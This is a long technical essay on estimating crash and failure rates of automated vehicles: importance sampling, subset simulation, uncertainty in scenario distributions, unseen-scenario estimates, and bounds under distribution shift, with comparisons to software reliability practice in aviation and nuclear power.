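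| Vehicle | Miles per accident | Plain tests needed | Tests with importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

With importance sampling, the second vehicle had an accident in about one test in 22. Weighting reduced this to roughly one in six million, which agreed with plain sampling. The two methods also agreed for each of five accident types, but the intervals are so wide that a bias of 10 or 20 per cent could go undetected.

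This is good evidence that the method works at crash rates close to those of human drivers, at least in simplified motorway traffic. The size of the saving is less certain. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times at each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the second vehicle needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, far fewer than the 23,200 in the main experiment. The surrogates also resembled the first vehicle because both used the same kinds of driving model, and a commercial system may differ much more from its surrogate.

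### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to a complete driving system in their Driving Intelligence Test, which complements the fixed cases of their Behavioral Competency Test. The system, Autoware.Universe, drove laps of the same simulated test track, which has six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. Each lap ended when the vehicle crashed or completed the route. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours on several cloud servers and gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

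The continuous traffic exposed failures that isolated scenarios could easily miss. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other. Autoware's developers have since fixed the fault. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which presents the traffic simulator, also describes a crash that took two mistakes by other drivers. One driver cut in and made Autoware stop. Autoware then pulled away very slowly, and another driver hit it from behind. Autoware would have passed a test that ended once it had avoided the first car.

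The crash rate is weak evidence for the method, because crashes this frequent can be measured without importance sampling. At 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 33,000 miles of plain simulation would give a relative error of 10 per cent. For a system as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take 33 million miles.

The estimate also omits some ways a real vehicle could crash. As in the Behavioral Competency Test, the researchers bypassed the perception software, so Autoware couldn't overlook a pedestrian or mistake a shadow for a car. They also excluded laps in which the simulator or the vehicle behaved abnormally, for instance when the vehicle got stuck, even though a car that stops in a roundabout for no reason may well cause a crash on a real road.

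The comparison with human drivers has also changed. Sun and colleagues had reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware and 1.86 per million for human drivers, which made Autoware over 2,000 times worse. They counted about 6,000 laps but gave the same 936 hours as the later paper, which may therefore analyse a subset of the same runs. More than half of the drop in the ratio comes from the later paper's higher human rate. The conclusion that Autoware isn't ready for public roads would hold even if either ratio were off by a factor of 100.

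### How much does a matching human crash rate prove?

Liu and colleagues also ran the simulation with only human drivers. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records, and the researchers take this as confirmation that the simulated traffic is realistic.

Most of this match follows from the tuning. According to the May 2025 version, the researchers used five years of Michigan crash data to set the frequency of drivers' mistakes, and the 3.00 comes from the same source. The match shows that the tuning worked. To test the traffic model, they would have to use it to predict something they hadn't tuned it to match, such as crashes in another state or the frequency of near misses. They also looked at the model's traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but had no real measurements to compare them with.

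A traffic model can also match the human crash rate and still give a very wrong rate for an automated vehicle. In one invented model, a human driver meets 1,000 dangerous lapses by others per million miles, and three end in a crash. In a second, the driver meets only 100 lapses over the same distance, but they last longer, and three again end in a crash. Both models match the recorded human rate. An automated vehicle that crashes in half of the lapses it meets would have 500 crashes per million miles in the first model and 50 in the second. Crash records can't show which model is right, because they don't include the lapses that didn't end in a crash.

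### A low estimate with a narrow interval

A single series of tests can give a badly wrong result even when the tests can produce every failure that occurs in operation and the traffic probabilities are exact.

In the 900-run example, suppose the system also fails in a second scenario, which the engineers don't suspect and which has a probability of one in 100,000. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million. The second scenario can occur only in the 810 runs drawn from ordinary traffic, and it doesn't occur in more than 99 per cent of such test series. When it doesn't, the engineers estimate one failure in a million, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. Their estimate is too low by a factor of 11, and they can't tell this from their results.

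In the rare series where the second scenario comes up, that one failure has a weight of 1.11, compared with 0.00001 for the others, so the estimate jumps to more than 100 times the true value. The estimates average out to exactly the true value over all possible series, but this doesn't help a laboratory that runs only one series.

A common check, that the weights average about 1, can't detect this problem. The average should be about 1 if the tests cover all of traffic, but the missing scenario would change it by only one part in 100,000. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough makes the problem worse, because the interval is narrowest when the unsuspected failure hasn't yet appeared. Feng and colleagues used such a stopping rule, but they could compare the result with millions of plain tests. Most users of the method won't have those tests, because they use the method to avoid running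 them.

Long drives cause a different problem, because the weights multiply. In the table above, the weight of the drive doubles each time a vehicle stays in its lane. After ten such moments, the weight is 1,024, so an unexpected crash would count for more than a thousand ordinary ones. This hardly matters in Feng and colleagues' 400-metre tests, which altered fewer than two moves per test on average.

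Liu and colleagues introduced their caps to balance the crashes between intersections and other places, but the caps probably also keep the weights from growing too large. If a cap limits the chance of a dangerous move to 10 per cent, ten uneventful moments multiply the weight by at most about 2.9.

### Learning from the system under test

A surrogate that behaves more like the real system is less likely to miss failures. Feng and colleagues suggest building it from test results for the previous version of the vehicle. Adaptive methods also update the surrogate during testing. *Adaptive importance sampling*, for example, starts with a rough guess at which scenarios are dangerous, runs a batch of tests, and shifts later batches towards the scenarios where the system failed. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) is a recent paper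 on adaptive methods.

Adaptation can greatly reduce the number of tests needed when the first guess is poor, but it can also reinforce a mistake. If the first batch finds failures with pedestrians but misses those with lorries, later batches will contain even fewer lorries. Engineers can limit the damage by drawing a fixed share of tests from ordinary traffic. They should also make the final estimate from fresh runs, because the earlier tests aren't independent when the results of one determine the choice of the next.

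Control variates use the surrogate in another way. Engineers run the surrogate and the real system in the same scenarios, and correct the real result by the amount that the surrogate's result happens to differ from its long-run average:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[F_i - \beta\,\big(S_i - \bar{S}\big)\Big]$$

Here $F_i$ and $S_i$ are the weighted results of the real system and the surrogate in run $i$, $\bar{S}$ is the surrogate's long-run average, and $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. The surrogate is quick to run, so engineers can find $\bar{S}$ almost exactly. The best choice of $\beta$ multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two results. A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the number of tests needed roughly fivefold, while a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9 per cent.

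### Approaching failure in steps

Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, doesn't need a surrogate. It splits one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. For a collision with a probability of one in a million, it could work as follows:

1. Engineers run 1,000 scenarios drawn from ordinary traffic and record how close the vehicle came to another road user in each.
2. They keep the 100 closest calls. The largest clearance among these, say 8 metres, becomes the first threshold, which about a tenth of all scenarios fall below.
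3. They make small random changes to these 100 scenarios to produce 1,000 new ones. They accept or reject each change so that the new set represents ordinary traffic with clearances below 8 metres.
4. They again keep the closest tenth, set a lower threshold, and repeat until about a tenth of the scenarios end in a collision.

If $C_j$ is the event that the clearance falls below threshold $j$, and the last threshold is a collision, then

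$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(C_1)\,P(C_2 \mid C_1)\cdots P(C_6 \mid C_5) \approx 0.1^6$$

Six rounds of 1,000 runs give a relative error of about 23 per cent if all runs are independent. Scenarios that descend from the same close call are not independent, so the real error is larger. To reduce the error to 10 per cent, the engineers need at least 32,000 runs, compared with 100 million under plain sampling.

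Subset simulation works when danger builds up gradually, so that near misses resemble the scenarios that end in collisions. Autoware often doesn't behave like this, since tiny differences in the starting conditions can decide whether it brakes at all. A scenario with a generous clearance may therefore be almost identical to one that ends in a collision, and subset simulation would discard it in the first round. Like importance sampling, it can then underestimate the probability of failure and still give a narrow interval.

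### What can be guaranteed?

Ruling out failures that nobody has foreseen takes many test runs, however the test scenarios are proposed. Two systems might behave identically, except that one also fails in an unsuspected scenario that has a probability of one in a million. If a test method proposes this scenario no more often than it occurs in traffic, it will usually take about a million runs to detect any difference between the systems.

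Engineers can at least report this uncertainty separately. In the 900-run example, the 810 ordinary runs contained no unexpected failures, so by the rule of three the total probability of unsuspected failures is below 3/810, or 0.37 per cent. This limit holds wherever the failures are, but it is 3,700 times as large as the estimate of one in a million. The engineers would need three million ordinary runs to bring it down to one in a million.

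The simulator's speed determines how many tests are practical. Feng and colleagues completed their 141 million plain tests in under three days on 500 processor cores, using simple models of both the traffic and the vehicle. The Driving Intelligence Test ran real driving software, and at its speed three million laps would take about 90 years.

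## How wrong can an estimated scenario distribution be?

An estimated scenario distribution can be wrong because there are too few recordings, because some types of scenario never occurred while the sensors were running, or because traffic has changed since the recordings were made. Recording for longer on the same roads reduces the sampling error and gradually captures missing types, but it doesn't correct for changes in traffic.

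### Too few recordings or too few simulations?

A simulated crash rate contains sampling error from the recordings behind the fitted distribution and from the limited number of simulations. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, measure the two separately. For one scenario category at a time, they multiply the exposure $\lambda$ by the crash probability $\mu$ to get crashes per hour. They then estimate the errors as follows:

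1. They count the scenarios in each recorded hour. The variation between hours gives the standard error of the exposure, $\sigma_\lambda$.
2. They fit a density to the recorded parameters with kernel density estimation and run 10,000 simulations with importance sampling. The scatter of the weighted results gives the error from limited simulation, $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$.
3. They draw a new set of scenarios from the recorded ones, equally large, in which some scenarios appear several times and others not at all. They fit a new density to this set and use it to reweight the simulations they already have. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the crash probabilities gives the error from limited data, $\sigma_{\text{data}}$. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.

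The combined variance of the crash rate is

$$\sigma_{\text{risk}}^2 \approx \lambda^2\sigma_\mu^2 + \mu^2\sigma_\lambda^2 + \sigma_\lambda^2\sigma_\mu^2, \qquad \sigma_\mu^2 = \sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sim}}^2$$

The system under test in the case study was a simple model of adaptive cruise control, with no human driver to step in. The recordings covered 63 hours. The figures after ± are standard errors.

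| | Leading car brakes | Cut-in | Slower car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenarios | 1,300 | 297 | 291 |
| Exposure per hour | 20.6 ± 1.2 | 4.71 ± 0.52 | 4.62 ± 0.34 |
| Crash probability | 0.73% | 0.19% | 0.92% |
| Error from limited data (percentage points) | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Error from limited simulation (percentage points) | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| Crashes per hour | 0.151 ± 0.033 | 0.0089 ± 0.0066 | 0.043 ± 0.024 |

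The error from limited data is 11 to 38 times as large as the error from limited simulation. More simulation can't reduce the error from limited data, because every simulated scenario is drawn from the density fitted to that data. Infinitely many runs would give the exact crash probability for that density, which may differ from the density of real traffic. For cut-ins, they would reduce the total error in the crash probability by only 0.2 per cent.

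Estimating the cut-in crash rate more precisely would take many more recordings. The standard error is now 75 per cent of the estimate. If it falls with the square root of the recording time, reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 3,500 hours of recordings. The existing data give an estimate of one crash in 113 hours, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about one in 50. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that an assessor could set a maximum for this upper limit, so that a safer system would need less precise evidence.

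### What the bootstrap leaves out

The real uncertainty is probably larger than these figures, because the bootstrap only resamples what the car recorded, and a single event can change the estimate a lot. After about 37 hours, the car was driving at 27.9 metres per second when it approached a vehicle going 11.5, and the estimated crash rate for scenarios with a slower vehicle ahead visibly jumped. If the recording had stopped before then, resampling could not have produced that event.

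The method also assumes that the estimated crash probability is unbiased, but the estimate fell as the researchers added data. They attribute this to the wide tails that kernel density estimation produces when data are scarce, a bias that resampling doesn't measure. In TNO's later comparison, the two estimators differ by a factor of about 40, which is far outside any of the error bars in the table.

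Cut-ins also seem to cluster. If all 297 had occurred independently, the standard error of the exposure would be 0.27 per hour instead of 0.52, so they estimate exposure only about as precisely as 80 independent cut-ins would. The first step of the method accounts for this clustering, but the bootstrap resamples cut-ins one by one, which treats those from the same driver in the same dense traffic as independent.

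Even the event counts depend on who analyzes the data. TNO's 2022 study reported 1,150 braking events from what appear to be the same 63 hours. That rate of 18.3 per hour is about two standard errors below the 20.6 in the table.

### An earlier measure of completeness

Developers may want to know whether they have enough recordings before they have a system to simulate. For this, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, use the expected squared difference between the true density $f$ and the density $\hat{f}$ estimated from $n$ examples, added up over all parameter values. Nobody knows $f$, so they approximate the difference from the estimate itself:

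$$J(n) = \frac{h^4}{4}\int \big(\nabla^2 \hat{f}(x)\big)^2 dx + \frac{1}{(2\sqrt{\pi})^d\, n\, h^d}$$

where $h$ is the bandwidth and $d$ the number of parameters. The first term reflects the detail that smoothing removes, and the second reflects random variation. A lower value means more complete data.

They applied the measure to about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving, each described by three parameters: average deceleration, drop in speed and final speed. About 800 events are enough to reach a value of 0.003 if deceleration is independent of the two speeds. If all three parameters depend on each other, their extrapolation gives about 28,000. They consider a value of around 0.001 necessary for studying edge cases. Extending their fitted curves to that value, well beyond the data, gives roughly 50,000 events with the independence assumption and ten million without it. If the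 assumption is false, an estimate from 800 events can reach 0.003 and still give the wrong density.

The measure is also a poor guide to crash risk, because common parameter values dominate it. If the true density in the tail is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, the squared difference there is less than a millionth, even though the estimate makes those scenarios ten times too rare. De Gelder and Op den Camp make a similar argument for their later method, which counts only errors at parameter values that lead to a crash.

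### How much of traffic has nobody recorded?

Both methods start from a known list of scenario categories. To estimate how much traffic falls outside the list, analysts can use a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher. If $n$ observations include $\Phi_1$ types that occurred exactly once, the estimated share of future observations that will be of new types is

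$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

If 10,000 observations include 120 types that occurred exactly once, about 1.2 per cent of future exposure belongs to types that haven't occurred yet. This is because, if we remove each observation in turn, its type is missing from the other 9,999 in exactly 120 of the 10,000 cases. A new observation is in much the same position as a removed one, so it has about the same chance of belonging to an unseen type.

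The formula assumes independent observations from an unchanging distribution. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) cites a limit on the formula's bias, which comes to 0.02 percentage points here. The random error is larger, about 0.14 percentage points by a standard approximation if 40 types occurred exactly twice. Lee and Böhme also use a search algorithm to find better estimators, but these reduce the typical error by only about a tenth.

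The result is the total probability of all unseen scenario types. As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out, it doesn't give the probability of any particular unseen event. It also doesn't show how dangerous the unseen scenarios are. If unseen types make up 1.2 per cent of scenarios, a system that fails in one in 12,000 of them already has a failure probability of one in a million, even if it never fails in any other scenario. A developer who wants a failure probability of one in a million would then have no room for other failures.

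Fixing every surprise that developers find may not make a vehicle much safer either. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that many different rare hazards together make up much of the risk, finding enough of them may be too expensive. Suppose a vehicle initially meets one dangerous surprise every 100,000 miles, and its developers fix each kind they find over three million miles. If there are only ten kinds, each occurring once in a million miles, they will find about 95 per cent of them. If there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles, they will find about 0.3 per cent, and the vehicle will be almost as dangerous as before.

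### Ruling out a missing type

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask how long engineers must record before they can call a list of scenario types complete. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, where the goal is to find how many random draws it takes to get every coupon in a set. They add a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability $p_{\text{new}}$ to the known ones, then simulate random draws until every type has occurred. Their answer is the number of draws needed to complete the set in, say, 99 per cent of simulations.

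For an invented list of 45 motorway types and an undiscovered type with a probability of one in 10,000, this takes 46,561 observations. Engineers who have made 50,000 observations without seeing such a type can stop. They would need about ten times as many observations for a type ten times as rare.

When the new type is rarer than all the known ones, the simulation gives almost the same answer as a one-line formula:

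$$S \approx \frac{\ln\big(1/(1-\tau)\big)}{p_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\tau$ is the required confidence. At 99 per cent and one in 10,000, this gives 46,052. At 95 per cent it is the rule of three.

The simple formula is also better when some known types are very rare. One of Hauer and colleagues' lists has 30 types, some with a probability of only one in 10,000. To detect a new type with a probability of one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, their method requires 46,007 observations for this list, while the formula requires about 3,000. Their method needs more because the simulation runs until the rare known types have also turned up again, which is unnecessary when engineers already know those types.

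A list can be complete in this sense and still leave out a fair amount of traffic. If there were also 1,000 types with a probability of one in 100,000 each, about 630 of them would not have occurred after 46,561 observations, and together these would make up 0.6 per cent of exposure. The Good–Turing estimate would show this gap, because about 290 of the rare types would have occurred exactly once.

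Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires independent observations and varied data. They note that recording for longer in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios typical of mountains.

### The answer depends on what counts as a type

The table applies the Good–Turing estimate to 10,000 invented recordings, sorted in four ways.

| How analysts define a type | Types that occurred | Types that occurred once | Estimated unseen exposure |
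|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway or other road | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Manoeuvre | 40 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Manoeuvre, road, weather and light | 900 | 120 | 1.2% |
| All of these, plus rounded speeds and gaps | 9,400 | 8,900 | 89% |

All of these figures are correct. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) uses the division in the first row as an example of categories so generic that they immediately give full coverage.

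Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect in data from movement sensors that people wore during everyday activities. They measure the share of the data that belongs to types with few examples. Dividing 14 activities further by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 44 and then 78 types, and this share rose each time, although the data stayed the same. In another movement dataset, divided still more finely, about 95 per cent of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

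Pal and colleagues found the same 95 per cent in 275 hospital admissions and take this as evidence of a general problem. That conclusion seems too strong, because they chose how finely to divide both datasets. They also describe the measure as a Good–Turing method but calculate their results from observed shares, so a type with no examples adds nothing to the total.

The coupon-collector method also depends on how finely engineers divide scenarios into types. If they split every type into ten equally common ones, each new type is a tenth as likely, and ruling out a missing one takes ten times as many observations. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to sort motorway scenarios into a preset number of categories, and discusses the trade-off between better categories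 and the amount of data needed. The network assigns each scenario to the most similar category, so a kangaroo on the motorway would end up in an existing one. The list would still look complete unless engineers also set a limit on how much a scenario may differ from its category.

Ideally, a scenario type is narrow enough that the system behaves similarly in every scenario of that type. For Autoware, though, a difference of about a hundredth of a second in the starting conditions could determine whether it brakes or crashes, and no usable list of types is that detailed. Engineers can at least report the unseen share for several definitions of a type instead of one.

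### When traffic changes

Even a distribution that describes the recorded traffic perfectly may not describe the traffic a vehicle will meet. Hauer and colleagues point out that drivers on German motorways must keep to the right-hand lane where possible, unlike drivers in the United States, and that some stretches of German motorway have no speed limit. Many European city centres separate bicycles from cars, while in India they mostly share the road. A list of scenario types from one country can therefore lack types that are common in another, and the frequencies of shared types will differ too. In road tests within China, Lu and colleagues found a much larger difference between regions than between weeks.

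Seasons cause a similar error, since even ten years of summer recordings contain no icy roads. A change in traffic rules can make recordings outdated as soon as it takes effect. After a new speed limit, for example, older recordings may still show how often cars change lanes, but not how fast they drive when they do.

When exposure changes gradually, adding old recordings can make an estimate of it worse. Suppose cut-ins become 5 per cent more frequent each year and a fleet records 1,000 hours a year. If cut-ins vary from hour to hour as they did in TNO's data, an estimate of current exposure from the latest year alone has a standard error of about 3 per cent. Pooling the last five years reduces the standard error to just over 1 per cent but makes the estimate about 9 per cent too low.

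Other drivers may also behave differently around automated vehicles. If people learn that these vehicles always give way, they may cut in more closely or pull out in front of them more often. Recordings from ordinary cars can't show this. Early trials may not show it either, because drivers need time to learn, and their behaviour could change again once automated vehicles are common.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) argues that developers need to collect data in their customers' vehicles, on the assumption that isolated roadside observation can't ensure representative data. Fleet data would also reflect new rules and habits, but they are available only once the vehicles are on the road.

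### A system changes its own exposure

Because a vehicle's own driving affects which scenarios it meets, a software update can change the distribution even if the surrounding traffic stays the same. Hauer and colleagues describe a version of a driving system that moves into a gap between two cars and gets too close to one of them. A more cautious version wouldn't change lanes there, so the recorded situation tests lane changing only for the first version, where it reveals a fault.

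A system can therefore do better in tests but fail more often on the road, as with the invented system C, which lingered in blind spots. Even a cautious change can have this effect. If a longer gap to the car ahead halves a vehicle's chance of failing in each cut-in but triples the number of cut-ins per hour, its hourly failures in cut-ins rise by half. Engineers can look for such effects by simulating continuous traffic, provided the simulated drivers respond to gaps as real ones do.

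### Bounds that hold under a wrong distribution

Engineers who don't trust their estimated distribution can still limit the damage. If no scenario is more than $c$ times as likely in operation as in testing, then

$$P_{\text{op}} = \int F(s)\,p_{\text{op}}(s)\,ds \le c\int F(s)\,p_{\text{test}}(s)\,ds = c\,P_{\text{test}}$$

With $c = 5$, a system that fails in one of 100,000 test scenarios fails in at most five of 100,000 in operation, whichever scenarios have become more common. The failure rate reaches this limit only if every failure happens in scenarios that are exactly five times as likely in operation as in the tests.

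The same argument applies to hourly rates. If a vehicle meets each scenario at most five times as often per hour as engineers assumed, it has at most five times the predicted number of failures per hour. This version also covers a system whose behavior changes how often it meets each scenario.

More general methods, known as distributionally robust, consider every distribution within some distance of the test distribution and find the highest failure probability among them. The result depends heavily on the choice of distance. One common choice is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative differences between the two distributions:

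$$D_{\chi^2} = \int \frac{\big(p_{\text{op}}(s)-p_{\text{test}}(s)\big)^2}{p_{\text{test}}(s)}\,ds, \qquad P_{\text{op}} \le P_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{D_{\chi^2}\,P_{\text{test}}(1-P_{\text{test}})}$$

If the only change is that fog makes up 2 per cent of the test scenarios and 10 per cent of those in operation, the largest ratio is 5, the total variation distance is 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.33. The table shows what each value implies for two systems.

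| What engineers know about the change | Upper limit if 1% of tests fail | Upper limit if one test in a million fails |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio is 5 | 5% | 5 in a million |
| Chi-squared divergence is 0.33 | 6.7% | about 570 in a million |
| Total variation distance is 0.08 | 9% | about 80,000 in a million |

All three limits are similar for a system that fails often, but only the limit on the ratio is useful for a very safe system. The other two allow a small amount of probability to move onto exactly the scenarios where the system fails.

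### Clean tests with the wrong proportions

The bounds above assume that the failure probability in testing is known. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) covers the harder case in which a system has passed all its tests, but the tests may have included scenarios in the wrong proportions. The paper is about nuclear protection systems, but its mathematics applies to any list of separate scenario classes.

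Suppose class $i$ has $n_i$ tests and a share $p_i$ of operation, and the system fails in it with an unknown probability $q_i$. The chance of a clean record is approximately $\exp(-\sum_i n_i q_i)$. At 95 per cent confidence, engineers can rule out all failure probabilities that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent, which leaves those with $\sum_i n_i q_i \le 3$. Among these, the operational failure probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$ is highest when all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. Therefore

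$$P_{\text{op}} \le 3\,\max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

If scenarios occur in the same proportions in testing as in operation, the rule of three gives the upper limit on the failure probability. Otherwise, that limit is multiplied by the largest ratio of a scenario's operational share to its test share.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes. If the classes occur in the same proportions in operation as in testing, the upper limit on the system's failure probability is 0.1 per cent. But the rarest class has only six tests, or 0.2 per cent of the total. If that class makes up 10.2 per cent of operation instead, the formula gives a limit 51 times as high. An exact calculation gives a limit of 4 per cent, which is 40 times as high.

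Relatively few extra tests can compensate for errors in the estimated distribution if they are in the right classes. With 300 more tests in the rarest class, the limit is only 2.3 times the original, even if the share of any class may rise by ten percentage points. With 300 more in each of the five classes, the original limit of 0.1 per cent holds for all such changes. In general, a class whose share may exceed its estimate by $\Delta p$ needs $N\Delta p$ extra tests, where $N$ is the original number of tests.

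This method is attractive for a short list of classes, but the number of tests it requires grows with the length of the list. Showing a failure probability below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. If a rare class could be more common than expected by one in 10,000, covering that possibility takes another 300 tests, so 10,000 such classes double the total. Like reweighting, the method requires the mix of cases within each class to match the mix in operation.

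*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a reliability bound by how often each segment of a program's code runs, and in some cases gives a maximum failure rate for any change in use. This probably wouldn't help much with neural networks, which run nearly the same code for every image.

### When the bounds become too loose

When several conditions change together, their probability ratios multiply. Suppose ten independent conditions, such as rain, darkness and roadworks, are each up to 1.5 times as common in operation as in testing. A scenario that combines all ten can then be up to 58 times as likely in operation, so the upper limit on the failure probability is 58 times the limit from testing. A developer would need 58 times as many failure-free tests to make up for this by testing alone.

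Missing scenarios are worse, because no finite ratio covers a scenario that the tests never include. Engineers have to add the probability $u$ of all such scenarios separately:

$$P_{\text{op}} \le c\,P_{\text{test}} + u$$

If $u$ is the 1.2 per cent from the Good–Turing example, it is 12,000 times a target of one in a million, however well the system does in its tests.

Engineers can reduce $u$ by defining scenario types broadly. If they fix the list of types and then observe three million scenarios without seeing a new type, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that $u$ is below one in a million. At 60 scenarios per hour, that takes 50,000 hours, which a fleet of 100 cars could drive in two months. But $c$ has to hold for every scenario within a type, and a broad type such as "cut-in" can contain dangerous variants that are hundreds of times as common in operation as in the tests. Narrower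 types make it easier to justify a small $c$, but then new types keep appearing and $u$ stays large.

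## How do aviation, nuclear power and language model testing handle the same problem?

Software engineers call the operational distribution an operational profile. It lists everything that users ask a program to do, with the probability of each item, and testers draw their tests from the list. The nuclear power and aviation industries and language model developers need something similar, but they get their probabilities from very different sources.

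### Profiles for ordinary software

John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs, helped to establish the method. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article for StickyMinds, he describes a product that forwards phone calls and faxes to wherever the subscriber is. The testers had 500 test cases to divide among the product's functions, and they assigned 85 of them, or 17 per cent, to handling fax calls. When the tests run, a control program picks functions at random, largely in proportion to their expected use.

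Musa says the probabilities are usually easy to find. There may be records from an earlier version of the product, and a company rarely approves a new product without estimating how often customers will use each function. He thinks even a profile with errors is far better than none. That seems right for deciding what to test most. It is less convincing for estimating a failure rate, which can depend almost entirely on how often customers use one rare function.

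The method also differs from real use in two ways. Within a function, testers choose among groups of similar inputs with equal probability, so faxes to local numbers might get half the tests even if they are nine tenths of the traffic. Testers also run critical functions more often than customers do. Both choices help find faults, but a failure rate calculated from such tests needs importance weights.

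The US National Academies state the principle more strictly, defining the population to sample as every possible scenario of use, including infrequent and exceptional ones, each with its correct frequency.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Airliners have the hardest target. The most often quoted requirement for their critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

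Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once in ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

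Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a clean record should make someone believe. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving a million. Even odds of surviving another billion hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer can reach those odds with less testing only by being very confident in the program at the start. The calculation also assumes that the tests match operation, so doubt about that match weakens the evidence further.

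Engineers normally repair the faults they find, which improves the program, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. The rest take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's IBM data as an extreme case. They put the share of "5,000-year bugs" at about a third, while Zhao and colleagues put it at over 60 per cent.

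Butler and Finelli extrapolate such a trend to see when it would reach the airliner target. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Even this estimate assumes that a line fitted to six data points continues for another eleven orders of magnitude.

### Three programs that vote

Aircraft makers protect against hardware failures by installing several copies of a component. A similar approach for software is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the system follow the majority. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version runs once per second and fails once in a million runs. The chance of a system failure is about one in 100 million per hour if the versions fail independently, but it could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't.

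Experiments provide evidence that different versions of a program don't fail independently. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and different versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams writing the versions never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

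Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each of two versions fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent across all inputs, both versions would fail together on one input in a million. If they are independent only among the hard inputs, both fail on one in 10,000. If hard inputs were ten times as common, joint failures would be too, so redundancy doesn't remove the need for an operational profile.

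Engineers also can't confirm independence by testing to the level they need. If single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely produce no joint failure, and the versions will look independent even though they aren't.

### What could supplement the tests?

A good development process is some evidence that the software is reliable, but Littlewood and Strigini show how little it supports. If a method has produced $n$ successful products in $n$ attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one succeeds is

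$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten products in a row have met their targets, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next one misses. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Combining evidence about the development process with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect it to be dramatically more.

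They recommend simple designs, small changes between versions, and safety functions separate from everything else. Above all, they suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extraordinarily reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by barring anyone from assuming a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have a second, separate safety mechanism.

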